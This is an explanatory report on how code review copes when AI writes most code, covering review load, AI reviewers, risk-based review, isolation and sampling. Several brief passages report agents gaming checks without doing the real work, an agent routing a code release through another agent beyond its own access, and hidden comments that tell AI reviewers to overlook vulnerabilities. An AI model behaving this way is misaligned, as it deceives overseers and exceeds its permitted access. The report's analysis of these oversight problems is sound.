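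These properties are a better first target for most software, because people can check a short definition once and apply it to many programs. Proving them would rule out many of the memory errors that AI systems have been finding in browsers and operating systems. It would not show that a program does its job, since a sorting function that always returns an empty list can still be memory-safe. It also would not determine which employees may read a salary file. The employer has to decide that, and someone has to write the decision down correctly.

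## Can review keep pace when AI writes most of the code?

Review has kept pace so far mainly because people look at a smaller share of the code. At one company with unusually complete records, the number of changes developers submitted doubled in about a year. AI reviewers took over much of the checking, and the share of changes with a written comment from a person fell by almost half. Developers did not undo changes more often than before, which suggests that quality did not collapse, but a slow decline would be hard to detect this way.

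### How much code AI writes

At the leading AI companies, AI writes most of the new code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. At Google, the share was 75% in April 2026, up from 50% the previous autumn and 25% in 2024, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026).

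Some engineers have stopped writing code by hand. Fortune (2026) reports that Boris Cherny of Anthropic had not made even a small edit by hand for more than two months. In two days he submitted 49 pull requests, which are changes proposed for review before they are merged into a project's main code.

These shares depend on what counts as code. An earlier estimate, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, put AI's share of merged lines at about 50%. The share was probably closer to 90% if the count included everything useful, such as scripts that someone ran once and threw away.

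Outside the AI companies, the figures are lower and less certain. In a survey by Sonar, which sells code-checking tools, 1,149 professionals estimated that AI had written or significantly helped with 42% of the code they contributed in 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). In open-source AI research projects, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found traces of AI in 17% of pull requests, which is a minimum because AI-written code is often unlabeled.

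Much of the extra code written with AI does not lead to more software releases. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub. By the time these developers had adopted autonomous coding agents, which write and change code over many steps with little supervision, they were saving 180% more changes but working on only 50% more projects and publishing only 30% more releases. IT Brew reports an even wider gap from the same research for agents that work alongside the developer, with 741% more lines of code and 20% more releases.

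*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) found smaller effects across 718 whole firms, where some developers use AI heavily and others hardly at all. Agents raised lines of code by 30% and pull requests by 23%, but had no measurable effect on the number of tasks and projects the firms finished. Chen and Stratton have good grounds for blaming review, because reviews also took longer, drew more comments and led to revisions more often. A shortage of things worth building could also explain why the extra code did not measurably increase finished work.

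### What happened to review

The most detailed record comes from a software company that gave researchers its data on 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. In June 2025 its chief technology officer asked engineers to double the number of pull requests they merged within a year. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, found that they reached the target in ten months:

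| Measure | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per developer per month | 21 | 44 |
| Lines changed in the median pull request | 35 | 61 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an AI review | 19% | 84% |

The company also had more active developers, so the number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level. The number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, which doubled the load on each reviewer. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved about twice as many without commenting. Because the total tripled while the unreviewed share went from 11% to 32%, roughly nine times as many pull requests as before got no human review.

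The company spent $856 per developer on Claude Code in April 2026, or about $19 per pull request. Reading a typical change of 61 lines at 200 lines an hour takes a person 18 minutes, which costs about $23 at the seL4 project's rate of $139,000 per person-year. One reading therefore costs about as much as the AI that wrote the change, although the $19 excludes the developer's time.

Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, but the amount of code to review may still have grown that much. Developers at large organizations spend 10–15% of their hours on review, according to *The End of Code Review*. Reviewing eight times as much code at the same speed and depth would take 80–120% of their hours.

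Waiting times have grown less than you might expect from these figures. At the company that He and colleagues studied, pull requests labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging than others of the same size by the same author in the same month. The company avoided longer queues by letting AI approve some changes.

Public projects on GitHub seem to have moved in the opposite direction. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that in mid-2025, more than half of the agent-written pull requests that projects merged had not been reviewed by a person. By early 2026 that share had fallen to about 14%, the same as for pull requests written by people. Both results could be right, because the company started with nearly all changes reviewed and was under pressure to merge more, whereas open-source projects started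 by merging most of agents' work without review and became more careful.

For 40.1% of the agents' pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had set the agent to work. Agents' changes get more independent review than people's if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author.

In the open-source AI research projects, human reviewers wrote about half as many comments per thousand lines as in early 2024. The drop was similar for pull requests with no trace of AI. Reviewers may be paying less attention, but the figure would also fall if changes got longer and reviewers still made the same number of comments on each one.

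Companies that sell development tools have published figures that seem to conflict. CircleCI, which sells a service for building and testing code automatically, found 59% more activity on its service but 7% less code reaching the main branch in the median team, according to O'Reilly. A few very active teams could account for most of that increase, which would leave the median team no better off. *Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026) reports that Google's 2025 DORA survey of nearly 5,000 professionals linked AI use with higher output and less stable delivery. This is a correlation between organizations, so it can't show whether AI caused the instability.

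### Why AI-written changes can be harder to review

Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, surveyed 2,590 people at a large software company in July and August 2026 and interviewed 24 developers. Among those asked how hard it was to keep up with reviews, 56% said it had become harder since AI began writing code and 22% said it had become easier. They also compared how often they met particular problems:

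| Problem | More often than before AI | Less often |
|---|---|---|
| The change was too large | 60% | 13% |
| The author could not explain or justify a change | 49% | 26% |
| The reviewer spent extra time on a poorly explained change | 42% | 25% |
| The code was subtly incorrect | 40% | 26% |
| The code broke the project's conventions | 33% | 34% |
| The description lacked needed context | 20% | 47% |

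The evidence is strongest for size. At the company He and colleagues studied, the median AI-written pull request changed 66 lines, compared with 41 for the rest. That is still far below the 400 lines that SmartBear recommends as a maximum. The typical change is still easy enough to read in one sitting, so the difficulty of review must come mostly from the number of changes and from a minority of very large ones.

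Many authors can no longer answer questions about their own changes. One reviewer told Newman and colleagues that authors reply, "AI just did this and I left it like that." Other reviewers were in effect coaching an AI system, with the change's author passing it their comments and bringing back new code. Written descriptions of changes have improved, however, and nearly half of respondents said they now lacked context less often. AI systems are good at describing what a change does, but they may lack the information to explain why it was wanted.

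AI-written code can also look right when it is wrong. One fix solved the reported problem but would have broken the way people view their mail about 99% of the time, and the team noticed only after merging it. Reviewers used to save time by reading reliable colleagues' work more lightly. One reviewer said every pull request now needs the same scrutiny "as if an intern has written the code".

The interviewees, who had unusually heavy review loads, complained of authors who ignored their comments and AI systems that repeated old mistakes, but survey respondents reported both problems less often than before. Code written with AI may also be no harder to work with than other code. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (Gullstrand Heander, Borg and colleagues, 2026) describes a controlled experiment by Borg and colleagues in which developers who extended code written with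 AI produced results as maintainable as those who extended code written without it. Borg works for CodeScene, which sells the measure of maintainability used in the experiment.

Evidence from actual reviews is also mixed. He and colleagues found that AI-written pull requests drew about 9% more human comments but needed no more rounds of revision. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) found that reviewers and authors in 300 open-source projects exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments over AI-written code than over human-written code. Neither difference is large enough to explain why reviewers feel overwhelmed.

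Old codebases may be an exception. Developers told Newman and colleagues that AI often copies outdated patterns because it can't distinguish them from current ones. At the company He and colleagues studied, adopting AI raised a developer's output by 44% in repositories created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the 12% increase was not statistically significant.

### Passing tests and being accepted

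Most measures of AI coding ability count a solution as correct if it passes a set of tests. A maintainer may still reject it because it duplicates an existing function, adds something nobody asked for or fixes a symptom instead of the cause.

Meta's TestGen-LLM tool writes tests and recommends them to engineers only if they pass automatic checks, such as whether they build, pass reliably and cover more of the program. Bhati reports that engineers accepted 73% of the recommendations, so they turned down about a quarter of the tests that had passed every check. Larger changes involve more judgement, so engineers could well reject a greater share of them.

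Developers also discard a lot of what agents write. In SWE-chat, a collection of 6,000 real sessions with coding agents, only 44% of the agents' code ended up in what users saved to their projects. Some of the rest was presumably early drafts that the agents themselves replaced.

Acceptance rates for finished pull requests look better but are hard to interpret. He et al. cite studies of open-source projects in which maintainers accepted agents' pull requests less often than people's. At the company they studied, the two were equally likely to be merged. This is reassuring only if review stayed equally strict, and half of all pull requests there received an approval with no comment.

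Tests can also fail good code. OpenAI examined 138 tasks that one of its models did not solve consistently in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark. It found serious faults in the tests or task descriptions of 82 of them (59.4%). A benchmark score can therefore overstate how much AI-written code a maintainer would accept, or understate how much of it works.

### How well AI reviewers do

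An AI reviewer now reads every proposed change to Anthropic's code before it can merge. The company tested this reviewer on old changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. The best AI reviewer in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* caught more than twice that share, but the bugs in Anthropic's test had all reached users, so they were probably harder to find. Catching a third of them is a gain, but its value also depends on how many false alarms the engineers would have had to read.

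Other companies report that most AI comments are correct. Gullstrand Heander and colleagues cite a ByteDance system whose comments were correct 75% of the time. At Ericsson, developers judged 96% of 206 AI findings correct, but only 69% of the correct ones important enough to fix.

Zhong and colleagues examined 278,790 review conversations in open-source projects and found that the projects adopted 16.6% of the code suggestions made by AI reviewers, compared with 56.5% of those made by people. The projects passed over about five in six AI suggestions, while Google tolerates developers ignoring up to one in ten warnings from a static-analysis check.

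That comparison is somewhat unfair to the AI reviewers. The data ends in November 2025, and models have improved a lot since then. Developers may also find it easier to ignore a program than a colleague. Nobody replied in 85–87% of the conversations that an AI reviewer started. But a suggestion that developers ignore has no effect, however good it is. The AI suggestions they did adopt increased the code's length and complexity more than adopted suggestions from people did, which leaves more to read in the next review.

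The survey by Newman and colleagues shows that AI review can help without removing the bottleneck. Of those who used it, 78% said it had improved the quality of their reviews and 68% said it had made them faster. Yet they found it slightly harder to keep up than people who didn't use it, probably because the busiest reviewers had the most reason to try it. AI review also creates work, because 89% of respondents checked whether AI comments on a change they were reviewing were valid. And 54% said that the AI missed important issues at least half the time.

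Gullstrand Heander and colleagues point out that studies of AI reviewers have mostly measured accuracy and ignored cost. They had three language models review and repair 465 agent-written pull requests and counted the tokens used. Each additional point on CodeScene's ten-point maintainability scale was associated with 3.5–6.1% fewer tokens. Reviewing a change to typical healthy code, which scores 9.7, would therefore use 22–35% fewer tokens than reviewing a change of the same size to typical unhealthy code, which scores 2.8. Unhealthy code seems to require more tokens because its files are longer, so the reviewing agents have more to read around even a small change.

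### When the writer and the reviewer are the same model

An AI reviewer is least useful where it shares the writer's blind spots. If a model writes code with a certain kind of vulnerability because it doesn't recognize the danger, it may also miss that vulnerability in review. Claude made a similar mistake when it wrote a specification from its own compiler code and left out the same keyword that was missing from the code.

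Many organizations take this risk. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and managers in which 47% said their organizations relied on coding agents to review the code those same agents had written. CodeRabbit, which paid for the survey, sells a separate AI reviewer and benefits if readers find this alarming. But Zhong and colleagues found a similar habit in public projects. Agents rarely reviewed agent-written code, but in 872 of the 928 conversations where they did, the reviewer was the same agent that had written the code.

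The usual remedy is to run several reviewers, preferably based on different models. Suppose each misses 28% of defects, as the best AI reviewer did in the *Lights-off* experiment. Three reviewers together would miss 0.28³, or about 2%, if their mistakes were independent, but still 28% if they all missed the same defects. Developers who spoke to Newman and colleagues rated multiple passes or agents among the most useful ways to improve AI review, though some noticed that their agents kept finding the same issues.

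A person is likely to notice different things than the AI does. In the *Lights-off* experiment, people found about 36% of the bugs that the AI had missed.

AI reviewers also have a weakness that people don't, because an attacker can hide instructions in a comment or other text in the code that tell the AI to overlook a vulnerability. *The End of Code Review*, which argues for relying on AI reviewers, concedes that nobody has a complete defence against this.

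### The case for ending human review

StrongDM, a software company, takes the most extreme position by instructing its agents that people must not review the code. Newman and colleagues report that OWASP and Debian, which produces a version of Linux, require human review of every pull request.

*The End of Code Review* gives the fullest argument for StrongDM's side, in three steps. It first argues that agents can serve every purpose of review. They can check every change for defects without getting tired, enforce a consistent style, and write explanations that keep the team informed. Unlike a person reading a change on a screen, an agent can also consult the whole program, its tests and its history, then fix the problem it finds.

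The second step in the argument is that having AI write code and people review it doesn't work. AI-written code looks plausible and passes its tests, so checking it properly takes more effort than reviewers can spare. They start approving it as a formality, which gives the team a false sense of security. If they do insist on reading everything, the queue grows as fast as the AI writes, and the team gets none of the extra speed.

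The third step is that review takes as many working hours as before, while agents leave fewer and fewer defects for people to find. At some point the hours cost more than the remaining defects would, and the paper claims that routine changes have already passed that point.

The conclusion is narrower than the title suggests. Agents would approve ordinary features, bug fixes and updates, but people would still decide on high-risk changes, new designs, regulated code that needs a legally responsible person, and anything an agent was unsure about.

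The second step of the argument has the best evidence. The study by He and colleagues found a rise in silent approvals, as we would expect if the argument were right, although reviewers commented as often as before.

The other two steps are weaker. The paper's main evidence that agents can review code is that they solve more than 80% of SWE-bench tasks, which test whether they can write it. The paper also cites older studies on the quality of agents' review comments. The *Lights-off* experiment suggests that people still find about a third of what a good AI reviewer misses. That may not justify the cost of human review for a minor update, but the paper offers no measurements to show which changes do justify it.

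### Accountability, intent and shared understanding

One reply is that somebody has to be responsible when a change causes harm. *The End of Code Review* argues that ethical questions belong in software planning and in monitoring after release, and that organizations can govern AI reviewers like any other automatic check. That works if someone is responsible for the check, but less well if everyone assumes that someone else has looked. One developer avoided running an AI reviewer on colleagues' changes because that would mean taking responsibility for verifying everything it reported.

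Checking intent is harder to hand over to an AI reviewer, because no reviewer can check code against a purpose that nobody wrote down. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 56% of respondents said they now put more effort into verifying that a change addresses the right problem, and 15% disagreed. One interviewee often asks developers whether they meant to include an extra feature that the AI added, and they often say no. An AI reviewer might not object to such a feature, because the code works.

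*The End of Code Review* also argues that reviewers rarely consider a system's overall design, so teams should settle the design in separate documents and meetings. That was a fair description when people wrote the code, but 71% of respondents said their reviews had shifted towards matters such as design and intent. In addition, 44% said authors discussed design with them less in advance, while 20% disagreed. When an agent can produce a working version in an hour, some teams skip the design discussion and argue about the code instead. For those teams, ending human review would remove the only point at which a second person considers the design.

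Teams also use review to learn how their software works. *The End of Code Review* proposes that agents write explanations instead, and recommends mentoring and pair programming to make up for lost conversations. Some of the loss has already happened, since 62% of respondents said that reviews felt less like a chance to mentor the author. 43% agreed that review had become less useful for understanding the code, while 38% disagreed. One interviewee had built an AI reviewer but would not let it run by itself, because reading other people's changes was mainly how he knew what was happening in the product.

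This is a problem for any plan that reserves human judgement for the most dangerous changes. People can judge those changes well only if they know the surrounding code, and many of them learned it by reviewing routine changes. The plan would need to include another way for them to learn it.

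## How can limited human effort cover a large volume of AI-written code?

People can't read everything that AI agents write, so they have to choose what to read and find ways that take less effort to limit the harm from the rest. Grading changes by risk, isolating code and requiring automatically generated evidence can each save a lot of reading, but each leaves some kinds of defect unchecked. Random sampling measures common defects well but does little to stop rare, severe ones.

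### A million lines a week

Suppose an organization's agents change a million lines of code a week, in 10,000 changes of 100 lines each. That number of changes is realistic, since the monitoring software company Datadog handles nearly 10,000 pull requests a week, according to AAIF, which promotes conferences on AI agents.

At 300 lines an hour, reading all of it takes about 3,300 hours. If each reviewer can manage ten careful hours a week alongside other work, the organization needs about 330 reviewers. At the seL4 project's rate of $139,000 per person-year, or $77 an hour, the reading costs about $257,000 a week. Having people prove all the code correct would cost $127 million a week at $127 a line, the seL4 team's estimate for repeating its project. Other assumptions give different totals:

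| Method | Needed each week |
|---|---|
| One reader at 300 lines an hour | 333 reviewers |
| One reader at 200 lines an hour | 500 reviewers |
| One reader at 500 lines an hour | 200 reviewers |
| Two readers at 300 lines an hour | 667 reviewers |
| Proof by people, at $127 a line | $127 million |
| Proof with AI, at the xv6 project's $12–27 a line | $12–27 million |

The proof figures are probably too low, because they assume the same effort for every line, and proof effort seems to grow faster than program size. Fast reading also saves less than it appears to, because hurried reviewers find fewer defects. At Salesforce, pull requests regularly grew past 1,000 lines, but the time people spent reviewing the largest ones levelled off or fell. The company concluded that reviewers were no longer really engaging with them.

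Small teams can also produce more code than they can review. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an OpenAI team of three engineers, later seven, whose agents built a product of about a million lines of code in five months. Reading only the finished code, once, would have taken about 150 hours a week, or 15 reviewers. The team made human review optional.

### Reading the riskiest changes

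The organization could spend most of its reading time on code where a defect would do the most harm:

| Code | Lines a week | Human review | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments, access control, encryption | 50,000 | Two people, at 150 lines an hour | 667 |
| Ordinary customer features | 200,000 | One person, at 300 lines an hour | 667 |
| Internal tools, tests, documentation | 750,000 | One person reads 2% of it | 50 |

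This takes about 140 reviewers instead of 330, and the most dangerous code gets more attention than before. But people read almost none of the other three quarters of the code.

Meta uses an automated system, RADAR, to decide which code changes need human review. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that changes at the company doubled in size in a year, while each developer submitted 51% more of them. RADAR first applies fixed rules that send some code, such as open-source code, to human reviewers. A statistical model then estimates how likely the change is to cause an incident. Finally, an AI reviewer reads the change and must be at least 80% confident that everything in it is safe. A change that fails any step goes to a person.

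The limits depend on where a change comes from. By default, only the safest 5% of changes written by people qualify, but the limit is 50% for some routine tasks that agents have done without trouble. Such a task must have caused no incidents in the past 60 days, and Meta caps the number of changes from each task that can be merged in a day. When a conventional program makes the same mechanical edit in thousands of places, people can approve the program once instead of reading every edit.

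RADAR reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720. Developers undid the changes it merged a third as often as other changes, and those it merged caused incidents one fiftieth as often. But RADAR chooses the safest changes, so these rates would be low even if its review added nothing. Better evidence comes from experts who examined the incidents and apparently judged that a human reviewer would not have caught any of them.

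A risk score can make human reading much more productive. Adams and colleagues illustrate the aim of Meta's score with an example in which the flagged 10% of changes include 60% of those that cause incidents. Suppose one in 1,000 of the invented organization's changes contains a serious defect, and reviewers notice half of the defective changes they read. At the example's rates, reading the 1,000 flagged changes would take 333 hours and catch three of the week's ten defective ones. Catching three by reading at random would take 2,000 hours.

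Grading code by potential harm fails when someone misjudges that harm. The Space Shuttle office limited one detailed analysis to functions it considered safety-critical, and so missed the error that nearly ended a satellite rescue. A score based on past incidents may also miss new kinds of defect.

Clinton explains in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* that Anthropic reserves human review for regulated or critical code, though some of its codebases still require human approval for every change. Clinton adds that the software company Intercom approves 19% of its pull requests automatically. Most organizations seem to have less definite rules. In the vendor-sponsored survey that Kerner reported, only 14% of respondents said their organizations had clear, consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-written code.

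### Limiting what unread code can do

Suppose an agent writes a program that shrinks customers' photos. If the system only lets the program read one photo and write one photo, a defect can spoil a picture but can't expose the customer database. People can know this without reading the program, as long as they trust the code that enforces the limits.

Proving a core of 10,000 lines would cost $1.27 million at $127 a line, or at most $270,000 at the xv6 project's rates. The organization would pay this once and then pay to repair the proof whenever the core changed, instead of proving a million new lines every week.

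The core has to be small. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* assumes that proof effort grows with the square of program size and recommends starting with widely used programs of under 200,000 lines. One candidate is Firecracker, the 50,000-line program that Amazon uses to keep cloud customers' code apart. On the essay's assumptions, proving it correct without AI would take 500 person-years. The essay estimated that AI would most plausibly speed up such work by 3 to 10 times over the next few years. The xv6 proof suggests that this estimate may be too cautious.

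An isolated program can still do its own job incorrectly. A payroll program, for example, needs permission to pay people, so it can pay them the wrong amount. Isolation must also limit what a program can do through other programs. Clinton describes an Anthropic agent that could read production logs and write reports but could not change code. After a model upgrade, it asked another agent that could write code to release a fix. A human review step stopped this, and Clinton concluded that an agent's access to other agents counts as part of its own access.

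### Asking for evidence with each change

People can also require agents to provide evidence that a machine can check. In *How the Claude Code team thinks about verification*, Osmani (2026) recommends three kinds of test when agents write most of the code. An end-to-end test operates the whole program as a user would. A property test checks a rule on many generated inputs, for example that no discount makes a price negative. A differential test runs two versions of the code on the same inputs. If a change was only meant to tidy the code, any difference in the results reveals a defect.

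If the rules and a summary of the results took ten lines per change, people would read 100,000 lines a week instead of a million, and 33 reviewers would be enough. But the reviewers would have no chance to notice anything the rules don't mention, such as an extra feature nobody wanted.

The number of tests is a poor guide to the strength of the evidence. In one study cited by Bhati, agents wrote tests about as often on tasks they failed as on tasks they solved, and many of the tests displayed values without checking them. In 13.8% of long tasks in another study, agents tried to satisfy the checks without doing the real work. People therefore need to control the checks and keep agents from changing them. Bhati suggests requiring more evidence for riskier changes, so that a database or payment change must pass many more checks than a documentation fix.

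Some evidence has to come from a person. In a survey reported in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 119 of 200 respondents said they asked for things such as a human explanation of the change, disclosure of AI use or a clear human owner before reviewing it. This moves work back to the author, who can do it with less effort than a reviewer unfamiliar with the change.

### What random sampling can show

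If a share *p* of changes is bad and reviewers notice a share *d* of the bad ones they read, the chance of catching at least one in a random sample of *n* changes is:

1 − (1 − *p* × *d*)ⁿ

For a 95% chance, the organization would need these samples, at 20 minutes per change:

| Share of changes that are bad | Share that reviewers notice | Changes to read | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | half | 60 | 20 |
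| 1 in 100 | half | 600 | 200 |
| 1 in 1,000 | all | 3,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | half | 6,000 | 2,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | one in five | 15,000 | 5,000 |

The last sample is larger than the organization's entire weekly output. Catching at least one bad change is also a modest goal. Reviewers who read 6,000 changes would see about six of the ten bad changes in a typical week and notice three, so the other seven would reach users.

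Sampling measures common problems much better than rare ones. If 20% of changes lack an adequate test, a sample of 400, which takes 133 hours to read, will usually give an estimate between 16% and 24%. The same sample has only an 18% chance of revealing any of the one-in-1,000 bad changes. Even if reviewers noticed every bad change and found none in 400, the true rate could still be as high as 0.75%, or 75 bad changes a week.

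Sampling gives almost no protection against a disaster that one change a year might cause. Reviewers who read a random 4% of changes have a 4% chance of reading that one and, if they notice half of the dangerous flaws they read, a 2% chance of stopping it.

Reviewing a sample can also help find mistakes outside it when agents repeat their mistakes. If one model has made the same mistake in 50 changes, finding it once lets the organization search for the rest automatically, as the Shuttle team did with its errors. But repeated mistakes also violate the formula's assumption that bad changes occur independently. If the mistakes are all in one batch of related work, a sample that skips the batch will miss them all.

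*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* proposes checking whether people understand a sample of the work, instead of checking the code itself. Independent auditors would choose a piece of work and ask those responsible to explain it without help from AI. If they couldn't, releases that depend on the work would stop until someone understood it. If a quarter of all work would fail, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one case. If only 5% would fail, the same chance requires 90 audits, so auditors would also look for warning signs. These figures don't include the possible benefit that people who know they might be audited take more care over all their work.

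All of these calculations are for accidental defects. Someone who deliberately hides a defect wants the checks to miss it, so rates measured on accidental defects are little help in estimating the chance of catching it.

### Slowing the inflow

With 100 reviewers, the organization can read 300,000 lines a week. If it insists on reading everything, the backlog grows by 700,000 lines a week. After ten weeks, seven million lines are waiting, which would take the reviewers 23 weeks to read. *The Final Bottleneck* points out that many changes in such a queue go out of date before anyone can merge them. When the essay appeared, the open-source project OpenClaw had more than 2,500 pull requests open. Another project, Pi, automatically closes pull requests from people its maintainers don't yet trust.

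A company could instead decide more carefully what to build. Harjot Gill, who runs the review vendor CodeRabbit, told Kerner that managers used to filter ideas before anyone wrote code, because engineers' time was expensive, but no longer do. Filtering ideas again would mean giving up some features, but the loss may be small, since much of the extra code written with AI never leads to a release.

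Lopopolo argues the opposite, that when agents work this fast, "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive". That seems reasonable for his team's product, a test version with hundreds of internal users. It would be bad policy for a change that could lose customers' data, because a later correction would not restore the data.

### When to stop checking

In principle, people should keep checking until the next hour costs more than the loss it is expected to prevent. An hour of reading costs $77 and covers three changes. If one change in 1,000 is bad and reviewers notice half, each hour stops 0.0015 bad changes on average, so the reading pays for itself if a bad change costs more than about $51,000. With the risk score, the answer differs between groups:

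| Changes | Bad changes per 1,000 | Loss per bad change at which reading pays |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged as risky | 6 | $8,600 |
| All | 1 | $51,000 |
| Not flagged | 0.44 | $116,000 |

If a typical bad change costs $30,000, people should read the flagged changes and leave the rest to automatic checks. Bhati proposes a similar rule but counts human attention separately from money, because an organization can buy computing power much faster than it can train reviewers.

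The rule fails when nobody knows the losses. Suppose that over ten years the organization merges 5,200 bad changes. One costs $500 million and the rest cost $1,000 each. The average loss is about $97,000, which justifies reading everything. But if the disaster comes in the tenth year, the average recorded loss for the first nine is $1,000, and an organization following the rule would read almost nothing during that time.

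Anthropic's Claude Code team follows a practical version of the rule. Wang (2026), in *How the Claude Code team does code review*, says that the team looks for the least human review time that doesn't raise the number of incidents or of changes it has to undo. An automatic classifier decides how many people, if any, must approve each change. According to paddo (2026), in *Claude Reviewing Claude*, merged changes more than doubled between June and September, while the share that the team had to undo fell by more than 40%. But paddo objects that Claude does all the AI reviewing. In paddo's own work, a second model reviewed 51 changes that Claude had passed and found a serious bug 29 times.

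The Claude Code results are good evidence about defects that show up quickly. They can't show whether lighter review has doubled the chance of a once-in-a-decade disaster, and they don't measure how well people understand the code. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports the team's claim that nobody keeps a complete picture of the code in mind. An engineer at another company, A Place for Mom, calls this problem "comprehension debt", according to AAIF. Two days' work now takes two hours, but the person who releases the code may not know it well enough to fix it in an emergency at night.

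The rule also fails when other people bear the losses. In NIST's 2002 study, users bore 64% of the cost of inadequate testing. A company that counts only its own 36% would start reading all its changes only when a bad one cost about $144,000 in total, instead of $51,000. Open-source maintainers have even less reason to check, because nearly all the benefit goes to others. Aviation rules avoid this problem by basing the required amount of checking on the harm a failure could do, regardless of what the developer would lose.
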